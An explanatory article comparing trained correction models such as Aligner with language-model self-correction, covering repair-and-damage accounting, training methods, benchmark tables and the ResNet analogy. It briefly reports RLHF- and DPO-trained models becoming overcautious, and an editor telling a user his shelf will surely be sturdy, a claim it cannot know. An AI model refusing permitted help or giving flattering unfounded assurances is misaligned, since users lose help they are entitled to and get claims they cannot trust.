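# Correction models that edit another language model's answers, compared with self-correction

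## What it means to edit another model's answer or one's own

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may give an answer that contains a factual mistake, a calculation error or careless advice. One way to address this is to have a model read the question and the first answer, then write a new version before the user sees anything. When the model that wrote the first answer also revises it, researchers call this self-correction. Other systems use a separate model, usually a small one trained for the purpose, which is called a correction model, corrector or editor. The best-known example is Aligner, from Peking University.

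### One draft, revised in two ways

*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which an angry parent has forbidden a daughter to watch YouTube and then caught her watching videos on her tablet. Alpaca-7B, an early open model with seven billion parameters, answered in one line: "You should take away her tablet privileges as a consequence for disobeying you." Aligner-7B, an editor of the same size, was given the message and this answer and instructed to make the pair more helpful and harmless. It produced five sentences that acknowledge the parent's anger, recommend an honest talk about the rules instead of confiscation, suggest a system for the daughter to earn her privileges back, and end on the importance of empathy. The edit reverses the draft's advice and keeps little except its subject. The new answer is warmer but inconsistent, because it advises against taking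 the privileges away and then suggests a way to earn them back.

Alpaca-7B played no part after the draft. The editor had no access to its parameters and worked from the text alone.

Ji and colleagues show only the editor's version of the line, so the following example of self-correction is hypothetical. Alpaca-7B would write the line as before. A second prompt would give Alpaca-7B the line and ask for criticism, and its criticism might be that the answer passes over the parent's anger and goes straight to punishment. A third prompt would supply the message, the line and the criticism, and ask for an improved answer. The same model parameters are used in all three steps, and only the instructions differ. Some procedures skip the written criticism and ask for the new answer at once, which Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call direct refinement in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own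 Mistakes?*. Aligner's editor also produces the new answer without first writing a criticism.

The faults a model finds in an answer depend a good deal on how the request for criticism is worded. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) gives a critic prompt for short-answer questions that tells the model to flag an error only where it can point to a factual mistake or a logical fallacy, to ignore style, and to report no errors if the answer is sound. The tablet line would very likely pass under that prompt, since it makes no factual claim. If the prompt asked whether the answer shows the parent any understanding, the model would probably flag the line. An editor's developers make much of this choice earlier, when they select the corrections from which it learns what counts as a fault.

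### Terms, and five questions to ask of any design

The upstream model writes the first answer, called the draft, and stays unchanged. An editor is a separate model trained to rewrite drafts, while self-correction is when a model revises its own draft. Self-correction is intrinsic if the model gets no external feedback, which is information about the draft from outside the model revising it, such as test results, search results or labels that mark the answer right or wrong. An editor has to learn the residual, which is the difference between the draft and the better answer. Ji and colleagues take the term from ResNet, an image-recognition network.

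Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, offer a medical comparison that helps to keep the jobs apart. The language model is the patient, a critic model is the doctor who makes the diagnosis, and a refine model gives the treatment. In their notation the language model turns an input *x* into an output *ŷ*. The critic turns *x* and *ŷ* into feedback *c*, which may be a score or a piece of text, and the refine model turns *x*, *ŷ* and *c* into a new output. Under intrinsic self-correction Alpaca-7B would be patient, doctor and treatment at once. With Aligner there is treatment but no written diagnosis. The comparison does break down at one point. Medicine changes the patient, whereas an editor treats only the text, and the upstream model will give the next angry parent much the same line. (Pan and colleagues also cover methods that retrain the language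 model itself, where the comparison fits better.)

Their scheme says who does what, but two systems with the same division of labour can still differ in their training and in what they have to go on. Five questions are therefore needed to tell the designs apart:

1. Who writes the draft?
2. Who criticises it, if anyone does?
3. Who rewrites it?
4. Which of these models did its developers train for correction?
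5. What information enters after the draft?

The table lists the answers for five designs. REFINER and Self-Debug are methods covered in the survey by Kamoi and colleagues. T5 is a family of small language models from Google.

| Design | Draft | Criticism | Rewriting | Trained for correction | Enters after the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligner | any upstream model | no separate step | editor | editor | nothing |
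| Intrinsic self-correction by prompting | one model | same model | same model | none | nothing |
| Intrinsic self-correction after training | one model | same model, or no separate step | same model | that model | nothing |
| REFINER | GPT-3.5 | a small T5 model | GPT-3.5 | the T5 model | the T5 model's comments |
| Self-Debug | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | same model, using a code interpreter | same model | none | results of running the code |

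Training an editor is different from giving it information about a draft. What the editor learned in training is general and was fixed before the question arrived, while a failed test provides information about the particular draft being edited. The two are easy to confuse because training can also give the editor something the upstream model may lack, and Kamoi and colleagues discuss fine-tuning alongside tools and search engines as a form of outside help.

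Even a very small amount of such information can matter. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested five models on four-choice questions, telling them only whether their first answer was right. All five were more accurate than under plain self-reflection, by 1.1 to 7.4 percentage points. Part of this gain requires no insight into the mistake, since a model that drops its rejected choice and guesses among the other three will repair a third of its errors. Additional material does not always help. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. It broke 100 when it also received an artifact that another model had written for the same task.

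The literature uses "self-correction" far more loosely than the definition above. Pan and colleagues put the word in their subtitle and include systems in which a separately trained model supplies the feedback. Kamoi and colleagues define it as refining the responses of language models with language models at the time of use, which would include Aligner. They also list a method whose inventors named it Self-Correction, and in one of its settings a small fine-tuned model, GPT-Neo, corrects the much larger GPT-3. By the definitions used here, GPT-Neo is an editor in that setting. A claim that self-correction works or fails therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the same model wrote both the draft and the revision.

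### Counting repairs and damage

A revision can make a wrong draft right, and it can also make a right draft wrong. Let *p* be the accuracy of the drafts, that is, the share of questions that the upstream model gets right. Let the repair rate *f* be the share of wrong drafts that the revision makes right, and the damage rate *b* the share of right drafts that it makes wrong. Wrong drafts make up 1 − *p* of the total, so repairs add (1 − *p*)*f* to accuracy. Right drafts make up *p*, so damage takes away *pb*. One revision therefore changes accuracy by

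(1 − *p*)*f* − *pb*.

This formula is an accounting identity, so it holds exactly for any set of questions where both answers can be scored as right or wrong. Reitich notes that the draft may come from the reviser or from another model, and the formula applies in both cases. Other papers use different names for the two rates. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the repair rate the Critique Score, and its Confidence Level is one minus the damage rate. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) calls them recovery and harm.

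Revision improves accuracy if *f* is greater than *b* multiplied by *p*/(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.5 that multiplier is 1, so an editor improves accuracy whenever its repair rate exceeds its damage rate. At *p* = 0.9 the multiplier is 9. Suppose an editor repairs 35% of wrong drafts and damages 5% of right ones. If the upstream model answered 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, the editor repairs 175 answers and damages 25, a net gain of 150. If the upstream model answered 900 correctly, the same editor repairs 35 and damages 45, a net loss of 10. At *p* = 0.95 the multiplier is 19, so even an editor that repairs every error lowers accuracy if its damage rate is above about 5.3%.

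Measured cases follow the same pattern. In all those below, models revised their own answers to questions from GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems) or BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). The "needed" column gives the repair rate, calculated from the formula, at which the revision would have broken even. All values are percentages except the change, which is in percentage points.

| Model and test | Draft accuracy | Repair rate | Damage rate | Needed | Change | Source |
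|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 71.0 | 44.9 | 8.3 | 20 | +7.1 | Yang and colleagues |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 93.6 | 23.9 | 3.2 | 47 | −1.5 | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-72B, GSM8K | 95.7 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 2 | +0.2 | Yang and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3 | 35.0 | 5.4 | 46 | −1.1 | Zhang |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 35.0 | 19.1 | 4 | +25.5 | Zhang |

GPT-4 Turbo lost accuracy even though it spoiled a smaller share of its right answers than Llama3-8B did, because it had many more right answers to spoil. Even with Llama3-8B's repair rate, it would still have lost slightly. Qwen2.5-72B repaired very little but gained slightly because it left almost all its right answers unchanged. When the upstream model is strong, then, preserving right answers can matter more than repairing wrong ones. The two models in Zhang's rows have the same repair rate, but the one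 that gained accuracy has more than three times the other's damage rate.

That last gain needs some caution, however, because a draft accuracy of 17.4% on GSM8K is oddly low when Yang and colleagues measured 71.0% for an older model of the same family and size. Perhaps something in the set-up hampered the first pass, and part of the "repair" is only recovery from that. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, show one way this can happen. A scoring program has to extract the final answer from free text, and it marks the response wrong if it can't. If the draft breaks off before stating a result and the revision states one, this can count as a repair even if the reasoning never changed. Chen and colleagues took reasoning that the models had already produced and forced an extractable answer out of it. Across 14 combinations of model and task, this closed a median of 71% of the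 gap between the apparent effect of revision and the part that came from answers the program could extract both before and after revision.

Accuracy before and after revision is not enough to determine the two rates either. Huang and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-4 fell from 191 to 183 correct answers out of 200 after revising its own work. Reitich notes that these totals fit anything from no repairs and 8 damaged answers to repairs of all 9 errors and 17 damaged answers. Finding out which happened requires a record of whether each answer was correct before and after revision. For repeated revision, one applies the same accounting to the new accuracy after each round. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) works this out in full.

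None of this applies to the tablet example, which has no right answer. For such cases, Ji and colleagues ask GPT-4 and human annotators which of the two versions is better, and report a net win rate. This is the revised answer's wins minus its losses, divided by all comparisons, including ties. If the edit wins 60 comparisons out of 100, loses 25 and ties 15, the net win rate is 35%. This does not mean that the answers became 35% more helpful. Like the net change in accuracy, the net win rate also doesn't show how many answers got worse, since 35 wins, no losses and 65 ties would give the same 35%.

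### How developers train these models, and three views on correction

Supervised fine-tuning further trains a language model to reproduce given target answers. If π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to answer *y* for question *x*, the training lowers the average of −log π(*y* | *x*) over the examples, which makes the targets more probable. A preference pair is two answers to the same question, one marked as better. The tablet line and its edit would form such a pair if an annotator had preferred the edit.

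Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses pairs of answers in two stages. Developers first train a reward model to score answers in line with people's choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In their usual form, both methods change the parameters of the model that answers the user, so people who can access that model only through a company's interface can't use them. An editor needs access only to the model's text, and developers can train one with supervised fine-tuning alone if the input contains both the question and the draft.

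Researchers disagree about what should correct a model's answers. Some favor a small trained editor, arguing that improving an existing answer takes less ability than writing a good one from scratch, and that one editor can serve many upstream models. Others think a model can learn to revise its own answers without a separate editor if it is trained specifically to do so. A third group thinks revision helps reliably only when it uses new information about the draft, whichever model does the rewriting.

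## The first view: a small trained editor should do the correcting

### Why use a separate model

To answer a question, a model needs the relevant knowledge and has to present it in a way that people find useful and safe. A trained editor starts from a draft that already has the content. Ji and colleagues argue that it can therefore learn what people value in an answer without learning how to answer, and that a small model is enough for this.

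Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Aligners*, put the claim into a simple mathematical model. They describe what an upstream model produces for a question *x* by a vector

φ(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + Σₖ θₖ*T*ₖ(*x*).

Here *f*(*x*) is the content of the answer, each *T*ₖ(*x*) is a style such as politeness, and θₖ is how strongly the model tends towards that style. The content is assumed to be hard to learn, because it takes a lot of memorized knowledge, and each style is assumed to be easy. A well-behaved model trained from scratch has to learn the whole sum, while an editor receives φ(*x*) as input and only needs to add *T*ₖ(*x*). In an artificial example with 100 input numbers and 50 outputs, 500 samples were enough to learn the style but too few to learn the sum.

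The argument holds only if the draft's fault lies in its style. If the draft gets a fact wrong, *f*(*x*) has to change, and the editor needs the knowledge that the argument assumes it can do without. Ngweta and colleagues' own results support this. They trained separate editors for ethics, helpfulness and factual accuracy, and had GPT-4 compare each edit with its draft, which came from Falcon-40B, Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B. Editors built on Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, won 73–76% of the comparisons on ethics and 82–86% on helpfulness, but only 50–57% on factual accuracy. Editors built on the even smaller GPT-2 Large won just 39–45% on factual accuracy. They concede that correcting invented facts may take more powerful editors.

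The remaining reasons are practical. Developers have to repeat RLHF or DPO for every new upstream model, whereas an editor trained once can serve many models. Because the editor works on text, it can also serve models whose parameters are secret. And the resources needed to train it don't depend on the size of the upstream model. Ji and colleagues estimate that for a 7B upstream model, DPO takes 1.125 times the resources of training a 7B editor, and RLHF takes 2.25 times. For a 70B upstream model and the same editor, the figures are ten times as high, at 11.25 and 22.5. These estimates are based on parameter counts and assume that all the models involved in RLHF are the same size.

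*MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for the upstream model Llama2-Chat-7B, training a 7B editor by Ji and colleagues' method took 237 GPU hours, while supervised fine-tuning of the upstream model took 247. Multi-objective versions of DPO and RLHF took 406 and 1,892 hours. An editor therefore takes about as much compute to train as ordinary fine-tuning of a model its own size, and the savings come when the upstream model is larger or the editor is reused. Users must also run a second model for every answer.

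### Earlier correctors

The idea of leaving a finished model alone and training another to repair its output is older than Aligner. In *Learning to Repair*, Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021) trained a corrector for proScript, an 11-billion-parameter model that turns a goal, such as seeing an alligator, into a partly ordered list of steps. In one example, proScript's list allowed driving to the zoo and getting in the car to happen in any order. A user objects with the general principle that you get in a car before driving. The corrector reads the list and the comment and produces an edit, such as inserting, removing or reordering a step, which a simple program applies to the list. Tandon and colleagues considered producing an edit easier to learn than writing a whole new list. Crowdworkers supplied 1,542 examples of a list, a comment and an edit, of which 843 were used for training.

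With the comment, the corrector produced exactly the reference edit in 38% of test cases. The same model trained without comments did so in 3.5%. Exact matching is a harsh standard, since a correct edit can be worded differently. Tandon and colleagues read 50 of the failures, found about half acceptable, and estimated the true success rate at around 70%. When they replaced the comment with an irrelevant one from a similarly worded list, exact matches dropped to 3%. They also tested storing users' comments and reusing them on similar goals, which raised exact matches from 6.9% to 16.7% on 72 altered test cases (for example, with a bus changed to a train).

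Tandon and colleagues showed that a system can improve after release without retraining the upstream model. Their result is weaker support for a *small* editor working alone, because their corrector was as large as proScript (both used T5-XXL) and almost all of its success depended on the user's comment, which is external feedback. The version without comments resembles Aligner, and it rarely found the reference edit, though it had only 843 training examples.

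Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, dropped the comments from their main experiments and did without human corrections as well. This is the method, mentioned earlier, in which GPT-Neo corrects GPT-3. It requires a scoring function *v* that can rate any answer during training. Training then goes as follows:

1. The generator, which is the upstream model, writes several answers to each question, and *v* scores them.
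2. The program forms pairs (*y*, *y*′) of answers to the same question in which the second scores higher.
3. It samples pairs with probability proportional to exp(α[*v*(*y*′) − *v*(*y*)] + β*s*(*y*, *y*′)), where *s* measures how similar the two answers are. A large α favors big improvements, and a large β favors corrections that stay close to the draft.
4. The corrector learns to produce *y*′ from the question and *y*, by minimizing −log *p*(*y*′ | *y*, *x*).
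5. The corrector's own outputs join the pool of scored answers, and the process repeats from step 2.

For arithmetic problems, the answers were short Python programs, and *v* was 1 if the program returned the right number and 0 if it didn't. The generator and corrector were both GPT-Neo models with 1.3 billion parameters. Welleck and colleagues ran the corrector on every draft, and separately on only the drafts they already knew to be wrong. The second method can't damage a right answer, so the difference in accuracy between the two gives the damage rate. The last two columns are calculated from their accuracies with the formula for a single revision. All values are percentages.

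| Problems | Draft accuracy | After editing all drafts | After editing wrong drafts only | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 60.0 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 98 | 1 |
| Four easier sets combined | 49.0 | 73.5 | 78.2 | 57 | 10 |
| GSM8K | 8.6 | 21.3 | 24.2 | 17 | 35 |

On GSM8K very few of the drafts were correct, so the corrector more than doubled accuracy even though it broke about a third of the correct programs. It probably broke them because its training included no correct programs that it should have left alone. Since *v* is either 0 or 1 and the second answer in each training pair must score higher, every pair goes from a wrong program to a right one.

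Welleck and colleagues then gave the same correctors drafts from GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. For the instruction-tuned version, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 45.0% on GSM8K and from 84.9% to 90.9% on the combined sets. But they edited only the wrong drafts. Breaking more than 22% of the correct drafts on GSM8K, or more than 7% on the combined sets, would have cancelled the gain, and the corrector had exceeded both rates on GPT-Neo's drafts. It may well do less harm to GPT-3's programs, but this experiment didn't measure that.

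Welleck and colleagues' results on toxic language don't have this problem, because they edited every output. GPT-2 Large continued each of 10,000 prompts 25 times and produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts. A corrector of the same size reduced this to 2.6%, slightly better than the 3.5% of the best reinforcement learning method, and the text remained almost as fluent. The same corrector reduced toxicity in GPT-3's output from 0.182 to 0.025, apparently also measured as the share of prompts with a toxic continuation. The same automatic classifier scored toxicity in both training and testing, so the corrector may partly have learned that classifier's quirks. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) cites this work for the conclusion that correction carries over to stronger generators. That holds for toxicity, but for arithmetic it depends on someone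 having picked out the wrong answers beforehand.

### How Ji and colleagues trained Aligner

No simple function can score the quality of advice to an angry parent the way a program can check whether code returns the right number. Ngweta and colleagues say the lack of such a function is the main obstacle to using Welleck and colleagues' method for broader aims. Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting written corrections.

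Ji and colleagues gathered 27,000 distinct questions from public sources, including the instructions for Stanford's Alpaca, conversations users had shared online, and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human preferences. Eight open models wrote the drafts: Alpaca-7B, three sizes of Vicuna, two sizes of Llama2-Chat, and two models they had made by repeating Alpaca's training on Llama2. After filtering, 57,000 question-draft pairs remained.

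GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections, human annotators 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat 7%. Ji and colleagues don't explain the remaining 23% or so, though some of it may be drafts that they kept because the drafts already met their principles. The human annotators first wrote a harmless answer, then used both it and the draft to write a final correction that was meant to be useful as well as safe.

The instructions for GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat are to remove harmful content, add no new information, change as little as possible, and leave a harmless draft as it is. The worked example in the same prompt changes much more than this. In it, a user asks how to embarrass someone who embarrassed them, and the draft's suggestions include messing with that person's belongings. The sample correction removes nearly all of the draft's advice and recommends confidence and self-worth instead. The tablet edit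 described earlier, which replaced the draft's advice with its opposite, is much closer to this example than to the instructions.

Further filtering left a training set of 50,000 triples of question *x*, draft *y*ₒ and correction *y*꜀. The editor's input is the fixed instruction "Editing the following Question-Answer pair to make it more helpful and harmless", followed by the question and the draft, and its target is the correction. Training minimizes the average of −log μ(*y*꜀ | *y*ₒ, *x*), where μ is the probability the editor assigns to the correction. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a different input, and Ji and colleagues say it requires changing one line of code. They built a 2B editor on Google's Gemma and 7B and 13B editors on Llama2, and trained each for three passes over the data on eight GPUs. Training can start with a warm-up phase in which the editor learns to copy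 drafts unchanged.

Welleck and colleagues' arithmetic corrector was trained without any examples of correct answers to leave unchanged. Aligner's training set includes drafts that needed no change, so its editors had at least some chance to learn when not to edit.

### Results on 11 upstream models

Ji and colleagues applied the finished editors to 11 upstream models without further training. Six of these had generated drafts for the training set, and two others, GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat, had generated corrections. Only GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Beaver-7B (a safety-trained model from the same university) had contributed nothing to the data.

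There were five tests. Empathetic Dialogues contains remarks about emotional events, such as the one about the tablet, and DialogSum asks for summaries of conversations. BeaverTails and HarmfulQA each contain 700 risky questions, and TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Helpfulness and harmlessness are scored by net win rate, with GPT-4 comparing each edited answer with its draft. The table gives the 7B editor's results in percent, with "BT" for BeaverTails and "HQ" for HarmfulQA.

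| Upstream model | Empathy | Summaries | BT helpful | HQ helpful | TruthfulQA | BT harmless | HQ harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27.7 | 6.2 | 18.6 | 16.3 | −1.2 | 25.8 | 28.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.6 | 6.8 | 9.3 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 7.0 |
| Claude 2 | 90.4 | 10.4 | 58.4 | 69.4 | 2.0 | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| Beaver-7B | 98.3 | 83.5 | 21.9 | 8.9 | 10.3 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | 99.4 | 78.7 | 34.9 | 38.2 | 11.8 | 47.0 | 70.7 |
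| Vicuna-7B | 95.4 | 73.6 | 26.4 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 29.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 94.0 | 49.5 | 37.6 | 21.9 | 2.7 | 16.6 | 18.9 |
| Vicuna-33B | 89.3 | 58.5 | 51.0 | −1.0 | 3.2 | 55.9 | 33.6 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 95.6 | 98.8 | 19.9 | −5.7 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 22.1 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 96.6 | 70.8 | 20.1 | 15.5 | 1.7 | 10.3 | 28.6 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 95.0 | 70.1 | 5.2 | −6.6 | 9.1 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Average | 82.5 | 55.2 | 27.6 | 16.1 | 4.0 | 21.2 | 26.4 |

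Ji and colleagues give two averages for how much this editor improves helpfulness, 68.9% in the abstract and 21.9% in the results section. Both come from the last row of the table. The first is the mean of the empathy and summary columns, and the second is the mean of the two helpfulness columns. Their two figures for GPT-4's helpfulness, 17.0% and 17.5%, differ for the same reason. They give only one average for harmlessness, 23.8%, from the two harmlessness columns.

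The lower figure is the better guide to an editor's effect on helpfulness in general. The empathy scores for most models are close to the maximum, and Ji and colleagues say they took 4,300 training prompts from the same collection as the empathy test. If this editor was trained on those prompts, it had practised on a kind of message that the upstream models may never have been trained for. In the summary column, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained between 6% and 11%, while the open models gained between 49% and 99%, so the column's average mostly reflects how weak the open models are at this task.

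Across all three editor sizes, six of the 231 results are negative. Three are for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, where every editor made the answers slightly worse (by 0.2 to 1.2), although Ji and colleagues write that the 7B editor improved GPT-4 on all five dimensions. The other three are on HarmfulQA, where the 7B editor reduced helpfulness by 1.0% for Vicuna-33B, 5.7% for Llama2-7B-Chat and 6.6% for Llama2-70B-Chat. The 2B and 13B editors improved helpfulness for all three models on the same test, so the original answers had room for improvement.

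Larger editors were not always better. The average for empathy rose with size from 66.6% to 82.5% to 85.6%, but on HarmfulQA's helpfulness measure the smallest editor did best, with 18.8% against 16.1% and 17.9% for the two larger ones. This is encouraging for the view that favors small editors, but it also makes it harder to predict how a particular editor will affect a particular model.

### Length and the judge

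GPT-4 wrote many of the corrections and was also the main judge of the results, so it may have rated edits higher because they resembled its own writing. Language-model judges may also favor long answers, and the editor made some answers much longer. GPT-4's answers grew from an average of 80 to 128 (presumably tokens, though Ji and colleagues don't name the unit), and Claude 2's more than tripled, from 26 to 90. This is surprising because the editor's training corrections came largely from models told to add nothing. The editor shortened answers from models that wrote long ones, such as Llama2-70B-Chat, whose average fell from 286 to 210.

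Claude 2's answers lengthened by far the most and gained the most in helpfulness on both safety sets, while Llama2-70B-Chat's lost about a quarter of their length and gained the least. Between these extremes, helpfulness did not consistently rise with length. Alpaca-7B's answers kept their length and still gained 34.9% on BeaverTails, and Vicuna-33B's became slightly shorter and gained 51.0%. A preference for longer answers may have inflated some results, but it can't explain the gains for these two models.

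Ji and colleagues also had human judges compare drafts and edits without knowing which was which. The comparison covered four upstream models but only the 2B editor. For GPT-4's drafts, the net win rate for helpfulness was 12.5% according to GPT-4 and 14.0% according to the human judges. For harmlessness it was 29.2% and 25.4%, and that gap of 3.8 points is the largest in the comparison. For helpfulness, the human judges rated the edits more favorably than GPT-4 did for three of the four upstream models. It is therefore unlikely that GPT-4 strongly favors its own style, at least when judging the small editor. The judges may still have disagreed about individual answers, even though their totals were similar.

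The human judgments used in the rest of the evaluation are less independent, because annotators checked verdicts that GPT-4 had already given and explained. Ji and colleagues report agreement of 80% to 85% among crowdworkers, quality inspectors and their own team, but people who have just read a confident explanation are likely to agree with it.

### Against fine-tuning the upstream model

Developers who do have access to a model's parameters could train the model itself. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO, and compared each result with the original Alpaca-7B plus an editor. With their own correction data, the net win rates in favor of the editor were:

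| Editor compared with | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +23.1% | +0.4% |
| RLHF | +24.4% | +21.9% |
| DPO | +49.1% | +0.1% |

They repeated the comparison with RLHF and DPO on three public preference datasets, and the editor did better every time, by 3.4% to 33.3%. They said models trained with RLHF or DPO tended to become overcautious or to miss dangers while adding information.

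The comparison favors the editor in a few ways, though. Alpaca-7B is a weak upstream model from early 2023, while the editor was built on the newer Llama2. The combined system also runs two models, while the alternatives run one. And the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning was a twentieth of the editor's, so part of the 23.1% may come from an undertrained baseline. The results support the claim that an editor can compete with retraining when the upstream model is weak, but they don't establish that it would outperform a carefully tuned model of the same total size.

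### The editor as a source of training data

An editor can also help retrain the upstream model. The upstream model writes an answer *A*, the editor revises it into *A*\*, and the two form a preference pair with *A*\* marked as better. Developers train the upstream model on such pairs with RLHF or DPO, then repeat the process with its new answers.

This procedure addresses a known weakness of repeated preference training. A model's answers change with each round, so a fixed set of pairs resembles them less and less. The reward model then has to score answers unlike those it was trained on, its errors accumulate, and the upstream model may drift towards answers that score well for bad reasons, such as length. Pairs made by an editor always start from the upstream model's current answers.

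Ji and colleagues tried three rounds on Alpaca2-7B. Ordinary RLHF and DPO made it more helpful but left its answers unsafe. Training on the editor's pairs improved safety as well, and helpfulness rose in every round. However, this was only one small model, and in their separate weak-to-strong runs, RLHF and DPO on such pairs usually made the upstream model less helpful. The procedure also requires access to the upstream model's parameters, so it loses one of the main advantages of an editor. In exchange, users no longer need to run a second model for every answer.

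### Parallel work and outside tests

Two other groups published related editors in 2024 and tested Aligner against them. Yang, Liu and colleagues built MetaAligner to let users choose the editor's goals. It receives a list of goals in words, such as "harmless" or "humor", along with the question and the draft. It can also follow goals that were absent from its training. With the 7B version, answers from Llama2-Chat-70B did 25 points better on specificity when that goal was added to the list. Aligner has some of this flexibility too. When Ji and colleagues instructed a trained editor to prioritize empathy, its edits of GPT-4's answers beat its normal edits by a net 17.7%.

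Yang, Liu and colleagues trained their own 7B editor with Aligner, Ji and colleagues' method, using only the helpfulness labels of HH-RLHF. They used it to edit Llama2-Chat-7B's answers and had GPT-4 compare the results with reference answers. Averaged over harmlessness, helpfulness and humor, the edited answers won 74.7% of the time, compared with 72.7% for supervised fine-tuning, 69.0% for DPO and 63.8% for RLHF, all in multi-objective versions. The editor's lead was larger on UltraFeedback, where it won 43.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best of the other three. MetaAligner-7B did better than all of them, mostly on goals the Aligner editor was not trained for.

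This is probably the best outside evidence for Aligner, because another group trained the editor and still found that it outperformed methods that change the upstream model. The evidence is limited because the other methods had to balance several goals while the editor could focus on one, and because a group that develops editors has little reason to fully tune the alternatives.

Ngweta and colleagues compared their own editor with Ji and colleagues' already trained one. To make their training data, they had Falcon-40B write a poor answer, a criticism and a better answer for each question, producing over 100,000 of these sets for each of their three criteria. They also trained small classifiers, called inspectors, that score a draft between 0 and 1. An editor revises the draft only if a score is below 0.5. A draft that passes every inspector stays unchanged, so the editors can't damage it.

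The Phi-2 editors with inspectors won only 35–39% of comparisons with Aligner's 7B editor on four categories of BeaverTails, but 60–65% on Ngweta and colleagues' own synthetic questions. Each side did better on questions similar to its training data. Ji's group had created BeaverTails and trained Aligner partly on closely related data, and the synthetic questions came from the same process as Ngweta and colleagues' training set. An editor that can serve any upstream model may still depend heavily on the kind of question it was trained for.

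All the tests of Aligner described here date from 2024, and the strongest models in them, GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old. Better drafts have fewer errors for an editor to fix, and its changes are more likely to make them worse, so Aligner's net win rates against GPT-4 may not hold for current models.

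## What is residual about the correction, and how far the comparison with ResNet holds

Ji and colleagues describe what their editor learns as "correctional residuals" and compare the editor to a ResNet block. The comparison helps explain why editing a draft might be easier than answering from scratch, but it is a poor guide to what happens when the editor fails, because ResNet has a fixed connection that carries its input forward and the editor has no such connection.

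### How a ResNet block works

A deep neural network passes its input through many layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Adding layers can make a network fit its training data worse, even though the extra layers could match the shallower network by passing their input on unchanged. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports this result for ordinary networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The 34-layer network misclassified 28.54% of the validation images, compared with 27.94% for the 18-layer network. The deeper network also did worse on its training images, which rules out overfitting as the reason and means that training failed to find a solution as good as the shallower network's.

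Suppose that *H*(*x*) is the output a few layers ought to produce from an input *x*. Ordinary layers have to learn *H* directly. In a ResNet block the layers learn a function *F*, and the block adds the input back:

output = *x* + *F*(*x*).

The best *F*(*x*) is then *H*(*x*) − *x*, which is the residual. If the input is (2.0, 5.0) and the ideal output is (2.1, 4.9), *F* has to produce only (0.1, −0.1). If the ideal output is the input itself, training can push the weights in *F* towards zero, whereas ordinary layers would need very particular weights to reproduce *x* after several nonlinear steps. With the additions, the same two networks had error rates of 27.88% for 18 layers and 25.03% for 34, so depth now helped. The learned *F* also tended to produce small numbers, which suggests that *x* was a sensible starting point.

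The benefit depends on the best output being closer to *x* than to zero. For an editor, the corresponding condition is that a good answer can keep most of the draft. The comparison therefore fits better when fewer things are wrong with the draft. It fits the tablet example badly because the editor kept almost none of the draft.

### The editor set beside the block

In the comparison, the draft corresponds to *x* and the editor's changes to *F*(*x*). Ji and colleagues call this "copy and correct". ResNet and the editor carry it out differently.

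| | ResNet block | Aligner |
|---|---|---|
| Input | a list of numbers | a question and a draft |
| How the input survives | the block adds it to the output | the editor writes it out again |
| What the trained part produces | the difference | the whole new answer |
| What developers train | all the blocks together | the editor alone |
| Result if all trained weights are zero | the input, unchanged | random tokens |

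ResNet's addition has no parameters and takes almost no computation. An editor such as Aligner has no equivalent operation, so it regenerates the answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). It keeps a sentence from the draft by assigning a high probability to each of its tokens in turn. An editor that copies each token correctly with probability 0.999 will reproduce a 200-token draft exactly 82% of the time. At 0.99 per token, that falls to 13%. Most slips will be harmless changes of wording, but nothing in the design limits how far the text can drift after one.

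Ji and colleagues give an example of this drift. A user writes proudly, "I put together a shelf with odd parts." Llama2-70B-Chat's draft congratulates the user, praises improvised solutions, and offers help with any concerns about the shelf's stability or durability. The 13B editor copies the first three sentences word for word. It then drops the mention of stability and tells the user that the shelf will surely be sturdy, which it cannot know. The last sentence runs to more than 60 words and ends with "achieving what they want achieved yet themselves (which is okay too)." A ResNet block with a badly trained *F* would still output *x* plus some noise, whereas the editor's output loses the end of a good draft.

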